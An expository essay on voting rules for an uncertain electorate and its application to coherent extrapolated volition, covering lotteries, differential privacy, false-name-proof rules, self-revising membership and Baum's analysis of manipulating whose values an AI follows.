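The linear median depends on where the options lie on the scale, not only on their order. If the scale ended at 80% because cities already cover the rest, the same divided core would get 49.75% of 80%, or 39.8%. Choosing where the scale ends therefore moves the outcome by about ten points, far more than the newcomers can. The result may also be nobody's favourite, though it can be a sensible compromise.

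Letting members report a range instead of a point can also reduce the jump. Lederer's *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) studies the endpoint-median rule, which counts each member's range as two ballots, one at each end, and takes the median of all the ballots. Suppose the 4.02 billion would accept anything from 20% to 45% and the 3.98 billion anything from 40% to 60%. The rule chooses 40%. If the 100 million who want 100% join, it chooses 45%, which everyone in the core still accepts. Lederer proves that this is the only rule that satisfies reinforcement, a version of continuity and four other conditions. One of the four requires the outcome to lie in the overlap if all the ranges overlap. Newcomers who accept nothing in the overlap remove that guarantee, but here there are too few to push the outcome outside it.

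### Leaving the choice to chance

Many options, such as three incompatible plans for governing an AI, don't lie along a line. A random dictatorship, which adopts the favourite of one member drawn at random, works for any list of options. When a borderline group f times the size of the core joins, the draw still picks someone from the core with probability 1/(1 + f), and in that case each option has the same chance as before. The chance of any option therefore changes by at most f/(1 + f). In the opening example, A's chance falls from 50.25% to 49.75%, while under majority rule it falls from 100% to 0%.

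This stability depends on the outcome being uncertain even without the newcomers. If the core splits five to three in favour of A, majority rule always chooses A, and the 100 million newcomers can't change that. A random dictatorship chooses B three times in eight, with or without them.

A small change in probability can also matter a great deal if the stakes are high. In *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*, Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026) measure this by placing voters and options in a space where distance represents dissatisfaction. They compare how far the lottery's result moves, on average, when one voter leaves with the average dissatisfaction under the best option. Suppose that all but one of n voters have A as their ideal. A random dictatorship gives the dissenter's favourite a 1/n chance of winning, which disappears if the dissenter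 leaves. The result therefore moves, on average, by 1/n of the distance between the two options, which is as large as the average dissatisfaction with A, the best option. By this measure, random dictatorship is very stable for a typical voter but not in the worst case.

The same feature is a reason not to use lotteries for large decisions. As with the spoilants in the parliamentary model, a tiny minority's wish for a catastrophe has a real chance of being carried out, even though a majority vote would always reject it. A lottery can also miss a compromise. If half the members give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives C 0.9, random dictatorship never chooses C. Each member's expected score is then 0.5 instead of 0.9.

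If a city uses lotteries for thousands of small decisions, every group gets roughly its share over time. With a single irreversible decision, one side gets everything, and the losers may take little comfort in having had a fair chance. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) contrast frequent, low-stakes decisions with traditional high-stakes votes, in which they consider randomization "only second best". They note that such votes have used it to break ties or to choose a winner when no option beats all the others.

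Someone who accepts all of this could still reasonably choose by lottery when two options are nearly tied, because the group then loses little on average. But a newcomer might change which options count as nearly tied, so a rule that switched from voting to a lottery at a fixed margin would still have a sharp boundary.

### Dividing time or money

Sometimes a group can divide something among the options instead of drawing one at random. A city can split a budget between a library and a concert hall, and a television station can split its airtime between languages. Aziz and colleagues study such divisions when each member either likes or dislikes each option. A member's benefit is the total share that goes to the options they like.

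The Nash rule chooses the division that maximizes the product of everyone's benefits, like the Nash bargaining solution. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each of the n members controls a share of 1/n and gives it to the most widely supported option they like, splitting it evenly if there is a tie. The egalitarian rule raises the lowest benefit as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

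Under the Nash and conditional utilitarian rules, a group with identical preferences gets a benefit at least equal to its share of the membership, so 10% of members who like the same things get what they like at least 10% of the time. If every member likes only A or only B, each option gets time in proportion to the number of members who like it, as when the Nash solution divided a day between drumming and silence.

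All three rules satisfy participation. The first two satisfy a stricter version, under which joining always makes a member better off unless they would get the full benefit without joining. The egalitarian rule doesn't satisfy this version, because a person who joins others with identical preferences doesn't change the outcome.

These results concern the person who joins, but the effect on everyone else can still be large. Suppose six billion members like both A and B, one billion like only A and one billion like only B. The options have equal support, so the conditional utilitarian rule gives each half the time. Add one person who likes only B. B now has the most supporters, so the six billion give their whole share to it. B's time rises to 87.5%, leaving 12.5% for the billion people who like only A.

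The Nash rule is much steadier here because the six billion are satisfied with any division. A single newcomer has almost no effect. If the 100 million all like only B, B's share of the time rises to 52.4%. That is about twice the change possible under random dictatorship, because the 100 million are weighed against the two billion people who care about the division instead of all eight billion.

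By contrast, the egalitarian rule gives A and B half the time each if the core consists of people who like only A and people who like only B, however many there are of each. Adding a billion people who like only B changes nothing, but adding one person who likes only C cuts A and B to a third of the time each.

Aziz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no rule for this problem can at once be efficient, never reward a false report, and guarantee each of the n members a benefit of at least 1/n. The Nash rule is efficient but sometimes rewards false reports. The conditional utilitarian rule never rewards them, but it can be very wasteful. Aziz and colleagues construct a case in which another division would give everyone about n^(1/3)/3 times as much benefit, or about 670 times as much with eight billion members. The case is contrived, and the rule did well in their simulations with small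 groups.

Division also requires a decision that can be split into parts. A group can set aside a quarter of its land for one use, but whether humans should ever build a certain kind of mind is a yes-or-no question.

### Choosing how much one person can matter

Under random dictatorship, an option's chance of being chosen does not depend on how strongly members feel about it. A lottery can instead favour options with higher total scores, and differential privacy provides a way to choose how strongly to favour them.

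Computer scientists developed differential privacy so that published results would reveal little about any individual. Applied to voting, it requires that changing one person's ballot raise or lower the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designer picks. The usual definition is about replacing one ballot with another, but the same idea applies when a person joins or leaves.

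The standard way to achieve this is the exponential mechanism. With members scoring each option from 0 to 1, it gives every option a weight of

exp(t × the option's total score)

and then chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight. A newcomer adds between 0 and 1 to each total, so each weight grows by a factor between 1 and e^t. An option's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^t. Replacing a ballot amounts to one departure and one arrival, so the privacy parameter ε is 2t.

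In a large electorate, limiting the effect of any one person reduces accuracy very little. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) apply the mechanism to other voting rules, scoring each losing option by how many ballots would have to change before the winner lost. They find that a private rule with m options picks the right winner with probability at least 1 − γ if this margin is at least 2 × ln((m + 1)/γ)/ε + 1. With two options and ε = 0.1, a margin of 116 ballots is enough for a 99% chance of being right. Even if voters scramble their own ballots before sending them, so that nobody has to be trusted with the originals, the margin needed for plurality grows only roughly as the square root of the number of voters. The square root of eight billion is about 90,000.

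Protection against a large group is a different matter, because the factors multiply. If one person can change a probability by a factor of e^t, 80 million can change it by a factor of e^(80,000,000 × t). Call this factor G and suppose the designer chooses it. When the core's average score for A exceeds its average for B by d, and the group's share is f, the odds of A against B are

G^(d/f) to 1.

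In the earlier example of the 80 million, d is 0.005 and f is 0.01, so the odds are only the square root of G. The table shows A's chances for several values of G, and for a core that prefers A by 0.25.

| Largest factor G by which the group can change a probability | A's chance with a core margin of 0.005 | The same after the 80 million join | A's chance with a core margin of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
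| 1.1 | 51.2% | 49.3% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 44.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 33.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 5.9% | over 99.9% |

With strong protection, a margin of 40 million points gives A only slightly better than even odds. Making A 99% likely requires letting the group change a probability by a factor of nearly 10,000, which is hardly a limit.

A different lottery wouldn't solve this. Suppose a rule picks the option with the higher total with probability p, and a group gives B the higher total. B's chance must then rise from at most 1 − p to at least p. If the group can multiply B's chance by at most G, p can't exceed G/(1 + G), which is 67% when G is 2 and 52% when G is 1.1. If the group can change a probability by at most 1.2 percentage points, as under a random dictatorship with the 100 million, p can't exceed 50.6%. A group whose share is larger than the core's margin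 can always change which option has the higher total if it opposes the core strongly enough, so no rule can be both decisive and stable in that case. As the last column of the table shows, a rule can be both when the margin is many times the borderline share.

The more options there are, the less a private voting rule can guarantee to favour the ones voters prefer, even when all voters agree. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a private rule must give every option some chance of winning. It also shows that a rule that treats all options alike can't guarantee that an option everyone prefers to another is more than e^(nε/(m − 1)) times as likely to win. Here n is the number of voters, m is the number of options, and replacing one ballot changes any probability by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose replacing 80 million of eight billion ballots must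 change no probability by more than a factor of 2. If everyone ranks the same 101 options in the same order, some option will then be at most twice as likely to win as the one directly below it.

Private versions of Condorcet rules have a similar weakness. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) constructs several by adding different kinds of random noise, and Li and colleagues find that the strongest general guarantee for an option that beats all others is a factor of e^ε. The guarantee has to hold even when that option leads by one vote, and changing that vote could make another option the Condorcet winner.

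Sakaue and colleagues use exponential weights to repair the flaw in random dictatorship. They consider every possible short list of options, in which an option can appear more than once, and estimate how badly each list could serve the voters given their rankings. Their rule draws a list, with better lists exponentially more likely, and then picks an option at random from it. If k of the n voters leave, and k is at most half of n, the resulting change is at most proportional to k/n times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of options. In the worst case, the rule's average dissatisfaction is also less than three times the lowest possible, which no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee. They don't have an efficient way to compute the rule, and they don't specify the constant in their bound, so we can't use it to calculate a figure for the 100 million.

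### Rules that ignore numbers

A limit on each person's effect doesn't limit the combined effect of a million copies of a digital mind, so decisions need a different kind of protection against minds that can copy themselves. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in online votes, where one person can register under many names. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by casting their ballot several times.

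*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies rules that meet both conditions. Suppose a newcomer joins with the same ranking as an existing member. By false-name-proofness, the member doesn't prefer the outcome with the newcomer. By participation, the newcomer doesn't prefer the outcome without them. Their shared ranking has no ties, so the two outcomes must be the same.

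It follows that the outcome depends only on which rankings are present in the electorate, not on how many people hold each one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that such a rule must treat all voters alike, even though neither condition states this, and that it can't treat all options alike. For example, suppose there are two options, and one member prefers A while another prefers B. Swapping the names of the options has the same effect as swapping the two members, which can't change the outcome. The rule must still choose one option, so it favours that option over the other.

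In a large electorate, the outcome depends almost entirely on the built-in favourite. Three options have only six possible rankings, and among eight billion people each ranking will have at least one supporter. The outcome is then the same whether 99% of the core rank A first or 99% rank B first, so neither newcomers nor the rest of the electorate can change it. With 14 options, however, there are 87 billion possible rankings, more than there are people, so a single newcomer could bring a new ranking and change the result.

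A rule of this kind also can't distinguish four billion copies of one mind from four billion people who independently agree. It takes influence away from the copies by counting them as one person, so it counts the four billion people as one person too.

The protection is also easy to evade if copies can differ slightly. In one of their proofs, Bonifacio and Fioravanti use a rule for choosing a set of projects. The rule lists each different set that members name as their favourite, and adopts every project that appears in more than half of the listed sets. Suppose some of the core want only a forest and the rest want only a railway. Each project appears in exactly half of the sets, so neither passes. If one newcomer wants both, there are three different sets, each project appears in two of them, and both pass. A mind that wanted the forest could make copies that each asked for the forest plus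 a different set of other projects, and each copy would count as a new view.

Strong false-name-proofness requires that nobody gain from casting extra ballots, whether or not the ballots are identical. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof that, when there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, the only deterministic rules that meet this condition always give the same outcome.

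The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer found in 2008 which lotteries satisfy the strong condition together with participation and treat all voters and options alike. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it picks two options at random and chooses the one everyone prefers, or tosses a coin if voters disagree. The rule limits newcomers' influence by giving even a unanimous electorate very little. Suppose there are ten options, everyone ranks A first, and the rule always uses the second method. A wins only if it is one of the two options picked, so its chance of winning is 20%. A single newcomer who ranks A last lowers this to 10%, and more newcomers can't lower it further.

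More is possible when people have simpler preferences. Suppose a group is choosing a set of projects and people's preferences are separable, meaning each person either wants or doesn't want each project, regardless of which others go ahead. Fioravanti and Jordi Massó found in earlier work that a false-name-proof rule that never rewards lying can then adopt every project that at least one person wants, or only those that everyone wants. In a core of billions, the first rule would adopt nearly every project and the second almost none.

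Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that if people may have any preferences over sets of projects, not only separable ones, no rule satisfies both false-name-proofness and participation while treating all projects alike, allowing every set to win and using only each member's favourite set. Their example of a non-separable preference is a hiring committee member who would gladly appoint either of two professors but thinks having both would be chaos.

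### Acting only on what wins under every boundary

The rules above all combine the wishes of a definite electorate. Another approach is to accept that the membership is uncertain and look for outcomes that don't depend on it. Voting theory has terms for this, originally used for elections with incomplete ballots. An option is a necessary winner if it wins however the missing information turns out, and a possible winner if it wins in at least one case. Here the missing information is which borderline members belong, or how much weight they have.

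Under a scoring rule, one can find the necessary winners without examining every possible electorate. To test whether A always beats B, one can take the core and add only the doubtful groups that favour B. If A still leads B, it does so in every electorate. Suppose A leads B by 40 million points in the core. One disputed group favours B by 25 million, another favours B by 20 million and a third favours A by 30 million. A beats B if all three groups are included or all three are excluded. But if only the first two are included, B beats A by 5 million points, so A isn't a necessary winner.

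With ten options, this takes nine comparisons, however many doubtful groups there are. It also settles more cases than the earlier check that every group would choose A on its own, because a group that opposes A may be too small to change the result. The test also works for partial weights, because the totals change linearly as a group's weight rises from 0 to 1. If A leads at both 0 and 1, it leads at every weight in between. For a Condorcet rule, the same comparisons show whether A beats every other option in all the electorates. The single transferable vote has no such shortcut, since extra support for one option can change which others are eliminated.

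The test also depends on which combinations of groups are reasonable. If every sensible definition that admits the second group in the example also admits the third, the electorate in which B wins can't occur, and A is a necessary winner. If each of the 100 million disputed members could be included or excluded individually, the test would have to consider an electorate that adds all 90 million supporters of B and none of the supporters of A. Hardly any definition of "human" sorts people by how they vote, so that test would usually be too cautious.

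A rule that acts only on necessary winners needs a default for when there is none, and the quality of that default matters as it does for a supermajority rule. In the example with the 80 million, the core's average score is 0.505 for A and 0.500 for B. If the default scores 0.1, the core loses 0.405 when the rule falls back on the default instead of choosing A, but only 0.005 when it chooses B.

The loss bound for additive rules applies to every possible winner, so when f is small, the core loses little on average whichever one is chosen. When every possible winner is much better than the default, picking one of them, even by lottery, makes more sense than doing nothing. The stricter rule suits cases where the default is tolerable and the action can't be undone, or where a wrong choice would badly hurt the disputed members.

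The rule also needs a list of reasonable definitions, and "reasonable" has borderline cases too. Suppose the definitions differ in how many of the 80 million they admit, but those admitted always have the same mix of preferences. B overtakes A once more than 50 million are admitted. If the most generous reasonable definition admits 49 million, A is a necessary winner and the rule adopts it, but if that definition admits 51 million, the rule falls back on the default. People who disagree slightly about what is reasonable can therefore get different results. Adding possible definitions to the list one at a time produces a sharp change at some point, for the same reason that admitting people one at a time does.

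The change is milder, however, because two lists of definitions that share at least one can't lead to opposite actions. A and B can't both be the sole winner under the shared definition, so at worst one list leads to A and the other to the default. Adding a definition to a list can therefore stop an action but can't replace it with another. A designer who is unsure whether a definition is reasonable can include it and risk only inaction.

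Requiring an outcome to win under every reasonable meaning of "reasonable" would repeat the problem, because someone would still have to decide which meanings are reasonable. Including every doubtful definition doesn't solve this either, since a long enough list leaves no necessary winners. For example, one definition on the list might admit a trillion copies of a single digital mind. If the winner is the option with the highest sum of scores between 0 and 1, that mind could block any option by scoring another 0.01 higher, even if all eight billion people in the core unanimously supported the first.

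## When the members decide who the members are

Whoever writes the list of reasonable definitions has more influence over the result than any ordinary member. The members can't vote on who counts as a member until someone has decided who can vote, even though letting them settle the question themselves would seem fairer.

### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem. A group that wants to choose its electorate by a vote needs an electorate for that vote. Choosing that one by a vote requires yet another, so at some point somebody has to fix a list without voting. The political theorist Frederick Whelan wrote in 1983 that the outcome of even an impeccable vote depends in part on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs. Robert Goodin quotes him in a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022).

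Theorists have proposed three main principles for deciding who the members are. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone the decision affects, the all-subjected principle to everyone who must obey it, and the affinity principle to people who share a nationality, society or culture. Suppose that adding some group would change the result of a vote. Under the all-affected principle, the group can object to its exclusion only if the result affects its members. Under the all-subjected principle, people bound by a country's laws can object, but foreigners ruined by its trade policy cannot. Under the affinity principle, the result ought to depend on who belongs to the people, because the vote expresses what that particular people wants. How much the result would change is not a reason to include or exclude anyone under any of the three principles.

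The first two principles are hard to limit. Goodin recalls that the political scientist Robert Dahl had a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results would affect them so much. An AI able to carry out CEV would affect everyone on Earth and perhaps everyone who will ever live, so the all-affected principle would extend beyond living humans. It might not even determine who counts before the decision is made. If the AI were choosing whether to create a billion digital minds, those minds would exist to be affected only if it created them. In the same collection, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius considers giving future people "guardian angels" who vote on their behalf. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the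 greatest sum of well-being.

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that the search for one general principle is a mistake. Rejected suitors are deeply affected by someone's choice of whom to marry, but they don't get a vote. Job applicants don't vote on a university department's hires, and whether the whole department votes or only a committee reasonably depends on things like the department's size and how divided it is. On this view, voting arrangements are a means to equality, peace, respect for rights and other values, and the right electorate is whichever one serves those values in the circumstances. That seems right to me for departments and states, and it suits CEV too, since Yudkowsky defends his starting list by its effects, chiefly that it gives people the least reason to fight over the AI.

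### How CEV revises its own membership

Because CEV is only a starting procedure, everyone alive today forms its first electorate. A majority of their extrapolated volitions can decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and the enlarged electorate can revise the procedure again. There are fewer than a million chimpanzees, so their votes would hardly ever change an outcome decided by summing scores. The electorate could also admit all mammals, or any number of digital minds, and their votes would matter a great deal.

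Deciding in rounds avoids circular reasoning. Yudkowsky points out that you can't ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because the question already assumes a definition. But you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more, then ask what that better-informed self would choose, and continue until the answer stops changing. A group can decide its membership in the same way. Yudkowsky allows that different starting points may lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. This is harder to accept for membership than for other features of the procedure, since a being might have a vote at one end point and none at another.

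The members can also vote to shrink the electorate. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to care about being good. The other 80% might adopt a rule that anyone with computing power may use it however they like, even to create and torture innocent beings, because the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or ensure that the 20% grew up to be equally selfish. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

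He declines to rule it out in advance. The programmers would have to write any list of inalienable rights, and he expects that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. The programmers may keep an off switch, possibly held by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and approve or veto it. He guesses that humanity's chosen successor to CEV would include a bill of rights, but the 80% would be voting on that too.

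Strength of feeling might protect the minority. If one strong supporter can offset six lukewarm ones, as in Yudkowsky's illustration of coherence, a 20% minority fighting for its place would outweigh a lukewarm 80%, so the majority could exclude it only if they cared about doing so. But when Yudkowsky reconsidered those rules, he suggested that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely, and the support of four-fifths of humanity might well qualify.

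### Repeated votes on membership

A starting electorate E₀ votes on its own membership, which produces E₁. E₁ then votes to produce E₂, and so on. An electorate is stable if its members would vote to keep it as it is. Suppose for now that everyone votes for the membership they like best and ignores how any newcomers would vote later.

Suppose the artificial share of people's brain tissue is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the electorate is everyone up to some limit. Each member would admit people with up to 20 percentage points more artificial tissue than they have, and the median member's choice becomes the new limit. If the limit starts at 30%, the median member is at 15% and the new limit is 35%.

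| Starting limit | After one round | After two | After three | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 37.5% | 38.75% | 40% |
| 31% | 35.5% | 37.75% | 38.88% | 40% |
| 90% | 65% | 52.5% | 46.25% | 40% |

Raising the limit by one point moves the median member, and so the next limit, by half a point. The gap between any two starting limits therefore halves each round. More generally, if a one-point change in the limit changes the next limit by s points, each round multiplies the gap by s. Mistakes in the starting list die out if s is below 1 and grow if s is above 1. If people are evenly spread, s is above 1 only when a person's preferred limit rises by more than two points for each point of their own artificial tissue.

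The outcome can be very different when newcomers help admit further newcomers. In the earlier example, with a core of eight billion and 100 million disputed members, suppose two more groups might be admitted: a billion uploaded people, whose minds run on computers, and ten billion digital minds that were never human.

| Proposal | Core members for | Core members against |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the 100 million disputed members | 3.98 billion | 4.02 billion |
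| Admit the billion uploaded people | 3.98 billion | 4.02 billion |
| Admit the ten billion digital minds | 3.6 billion | 4.4 billion |

If the process starts with the core alone, all three proposals fail and the electorate stays at eight billion. Including the 100 million from the start makes the electorate little more than 1% larger. If 90 million of them favour admitting each of the other groups, the uploaded people get in by 4.07 billion votes to 4.03 billion. If all the uploaded people then support the digital minds, that proposal passes by 4.69 billion to 4.41 billion, though it would have failed by a wide margin if it had come up first. The electorate ends at 19.1 billion, and the original core makes up 42% of it.

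A further reason why the two paths don't meet is that a group gains a vote on its own status once it's in. Suppose a share p of the core wants the group as members, and the group's size is f times the core's. Under majority rule, the group gets in only if p is above one half. Once in, if all its members vote to stay, it can't be expelled as long as

p > (1 − f) / 2.

Between those two values, the core alone would keep the group out and the enlarged electorate would keep it in, so both memberships are stable. This range runs from about 49.4% to 50% for the 100 million, and from 33.3% to 50% for a group one-third the size of the core. A group larger than the core can keep its place even if the entire core votes to remove it. The members therefore can't be relied on to correct a starting list that was too generous or too strict.

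Requiring a two-thirds majority for membership changes would stop the cascade, because none of the three proposals comes close to that share in either electorate. The two electorates would stay at 8 billion and 8.1 billion. But the requirement would also stop the process from correcting mistakes. In the example with artificial brain tissue, every limit between 30% and 60% would become stable, so an electorate that started at 31% would stay there.

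Some processes never settle. If members can only admit or only expel, the process must end because it will run out of people to admit or expel. When they can do both, electorate A might vote to become B, B might vote to become C, and C might vote to become A again.

### Members who think ahead

People who will be affected by newcomers' votes have good reason to consider those votes before admitting them, and idealized members of humanity presumably would. *Voting for Voters*, by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, studies a society whose members elect further members over a fixed number of periods. One vote is enough to admit a candidate, nobody ever leaves, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences. In the simplest version, a member gains 1 per period for each "friend" in the society, meaning someone they want there, and loses slightly more than 1 per period for each "enemy".

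Voting for one's friends is a sound strategy when there is only one period, but with more periods a member may do better to keep a friend out for a while. Suppose there are two periods, and a founder's only friend, if invited in the first, would bring in three of the founder's enemies in the second. Inviting the friend in the first period gives the founder 2 for the friend and −3 for the enemies, a total of about −1. Waiting until the second gives 1.

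Waiting is hard to sustain when others can also invite people. Barberà and colleagues put this founder with two others, one of whom has four friends who would together bring in only three enemies. That founder gains by inviting all four at once. Some of the unwanted newcomers are then coming anyway, so the other newly added founder loses little by inviting friends early, and after that the original founder loses little by doing the same. Everyone invites their friends immediately, and the three founders end up with about −14, −10 and −2. If all had waited until the last period, they would have had about −5, −3 and 1.

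A member can also benefit from voting for an enemy. In one example with four periods, a founder has five friends, each of whom wants to admit a different candidate whom the founder dislikes. Those five candidates all want to admit another, D, and D wants to admit E.

| What the founder does | Founder's approximate total |
|---|---|
| Invites the five friends at once | 4 |
| Waits one period, then invites them | 10 |
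| Invites the five friends and E at once | 11 |

The five friends dislike D, and their protégés dislike E. If E is absent, the protégés will put off inviting D until the last period, because D would bring E. The friends can therefore bring their protégés in early without having to put up with D for long. If E is already a member, the protégés have no reason to delay inviting D, so the friends wait until the last period to bring their protégés in, which suits the founder. The margin over waiting is small, but the example shows that a vote to admit someone doesn't necessarily mean the voter wants them there.

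This manoeuvring is unnecessary if friendship is transitive, meaning that a friend's friends are always one's own friends. Everyone inviting all their friends immediately is then an equilibrium. The corresponding condition in CEV would be that the beings people want to admit would not admit anyone those people object to. This might be true of the chimpanzees that sympathetic humans want to admit, but it seems much less likely to be true of digital minds with political aims of their own.

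In *Dynamic Voting in Clubs*, first circulated in 1999, the economist Kevin Roberts ranks people by seniority and assumes that a club includes everyone up to some rank. A majority of the current club chooses the next period's size, so a change in size also changes who the median voter is. Under his assumptions about preferences, the club either grows or shrinks until it settles. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave a more general account in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). When members care mostly about where the process ends and their preferences don't form cycles, a membership is stable unless enough current members to force a change prefer another stable membership.

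Because of that last condition, an arrangement can be safe because the alternatives to it are unstable. Suppose an electorate consists of equal blocs, and expelling anyone takes 80% of the members. Each bloc cares most about staying in. After that, it prefers a smaller electorate, because new votes dilute the old ones, which is Goodin's explanation of why voters resist extending the franchise. If there are five blocs, four of them will expel the fifth. None of the four can be expelled afterwards, because three blocs out of four are only 75%.

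With six blocs, five of them have 83% and could expel the sixth, but one of the remaining five would be expelled next. If that bloc can see this coming, it votes against the first expulsion, support falls to 67%, and all six remain. Adding a sixth bloc therefore changes the final number from four to six. It also saves the fifth bloc, which has reason to welcome the newcomers even if it dislikes what they stand for. If members didn't think ahead, the number of blocs would fall from six to five and then to four.

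The example also applies to Yudkowsky's 80%. A majority that agrees about everything can exclude the rest without its members worrying that they will be excluded later. If the majority is a coalition of factions, some of them might be excluded next, so those factions have a selfish reason to defend the 20%. This protection depends on the number of blocs, though, and it fails when there are five.

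### Moving the boundary on purpose

People who care about a decision's result also have reasons to change its electorate from outside. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls an action manipulation if it changes society's combined values in a way that gives the actor a result they prefer. Designers can manipulate membership by writing a rule that counts only their allies, and others can do so under a fixed rule by changing who exists to be counted.

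In the opening example, where A leads B by 40 million votes among the core, supporters of B could win by having the 100 million admitted. They could also make just over 40 million copies of a digital mind that agreed with them, if copies counted, or kill just over 40 million supporters of A. A random dictatorship has no such threshold, and each extra copy raises B's chance of winning by about one in sixteen billion. A smooth rule like this removes the large reward for a small manipulation but leaves some reward for every manipulation, even when one side is far ahead.

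Baum thinks laws against murder would usually discourage people from killing to change whose values an AI follows, and that states would seldom kill on the necessary scale just for that influence. They could make an exception for a superintelligent AI. He imagines one country that invests in AI research and another that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive. The second then kills the first country's population, and the AI follows the values of the survivors. The attacker could also miscalculate and cause a disaster for everyone, including itself. Countries took that risk when they planned nuclear wars before anyone had discovered nuclear winter.

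Such a rule also rewards killings that happened long ago. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger part of the world's population today if not for genocide, although imported diseases make it hard to say how much larger. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. An AI that counts whoever is now alive would give those values less weight because of the killing, and Baum compares this result to the principle that might makes right.

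A rule about membership doesn't by itself condemn any of this. If the members are all living adults, the dead are no longer members, so the AI counts everyone it should. Baum notes that one can still condemn the killing because a society has outlawed it through collective decisions, or because it is wrong under another ethical theory. In an authoritarian country, where the laws don't come from collective decisions, only the second reason applies. He takes this as an argument against basing an AI's ethics on collective values alone.

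Designers could reduce the incentive to kill or copy people by counting everyone who was alive on a fixed date, including those who died later. Killings and copies after that date would not change the result, provided that the AI could still work out what the dead had wanted. The date would have to fall before anyone expected the AI to be built, and everyone born since would be left out. The rule would also not correct for earlier killings, because nobody can list the people who would otherwise have been born.

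Manipulation by the designers is harder to detect. Baum points out that several rules on membership are ethically defensible, so a designer could predict the result of each and pick the one whose result they liked. The choice would look the same as an honest one. Yudkowsky worries similarly about programmers who keep trying new versions of the procedure until one suits them, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow about three attempts, or 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen, or 4 bits.

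The designers' motives matter only if the defensible rules lead to different results, because otherwise choosing among them doesn't affect the decision. If the results do differ, the designers could commit to a rule before anyone can predict its result. That would be difficult when the options are already well known and polls show which groups support each one.

Some manipulations are good. The campaign for women's suffrage was a manipulation under Baum's broad definition, since it changed the electorate in order to change its decisions. A ban on every attempt to change who is counted would protect whatever boundary was drawn first. Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones, and that they can't get it from society's combined values, because the manipulations affect those values. One of his suggestions is an AI that mainly maximizes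 total well-being and follows collective values where doing so reduces well-being only slightly. People would then gain less by changing who is counted, but the designers would still have to decide, without a vote, how to measure well-being and whose well-being counts.

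## Probability models and simulations

The reward for changing who is counted depends on how close the decision would otherwise be. Every deterministic rule that can give more than one result has some electorate where one arrival or departure would change the result, but that doesn't show how often real electorates are in this position. To estimate this, theorists choose a probability distribution for members' preferences and work out how often a small group could change the winner. The answer depends heavily on the distribution.

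### Eight billion coin tosses

In the simplest model, called impartial culture, each member picks one of the possible rankings at random, independently of everyone else. With two options, A and B, each member in effect tosses a fair coin that adds one to A's lead over B or subtracts one from it. Most of the tosses cancel out, so the lead is typically about √n in size, where n is the number of members, or about 90,000 for a core of eight billion.

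If k newcomers all oppose the winner, they change the result when the winner's lead is smaller than k. If the n original voters choose independently and are equally likely to pick either of two options, the chance of this is about 0.8 × k/√n for small k.

| Newcomers who all oppose the winner | Share of the core (f) | Chance that they change the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.00000001% | 1 in 112,000 |
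| 1,000 | 0.0000125% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.000125% | 8.9% |
| 90,000 | 0.0011% | 69% |
| 270,000 | 0.0034% | 99.7% |

A group of about 0.001% can therefore decide the outcome if the core splits as evenly as fair coin tosses would. If the coin is slightly biased, the group must be much larger. When each member prefers A with a probability of 50.1%, A's expected lead is 16 million, and chance still moves it by only about 90,000 either way. Fifteen million newcomers who want B would then succeed in only one case in 10²⁸, while 17 million would almost always succeed.

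The lead of 40 million in the opening example is about 450 times √n, so coin tosses would practically never produce it. The disputed members changed that result because there were enough of them to outweigh a real difference of opinion.

### Preferences chosen by an adversary

Impartial culture is a poor description of real voters, and nobody knows what distribution the extrapolated wishes of humanity would follow. Xia's three-step semi-random model addresses this uncertainty by taking the worst case among many distributions.

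1. The modeller specifies a set of allowed distributions over rankings. An adversary assigns one of them to each member, choosing the assignment that makes the result easiest to change.
2. Each member draws a ranking from the assigned distribution, independently of the others.
3. A second adversary looks at the rankings and alters up to a share ψ of them. If ψ is zero, this step does nothing.

Xia illustrates the first step with two distributions over the rankings of three options.

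| Ranking | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| ACB | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| BCA | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| BAC | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| CAB | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| CBA | 1/12 | 1/4 |

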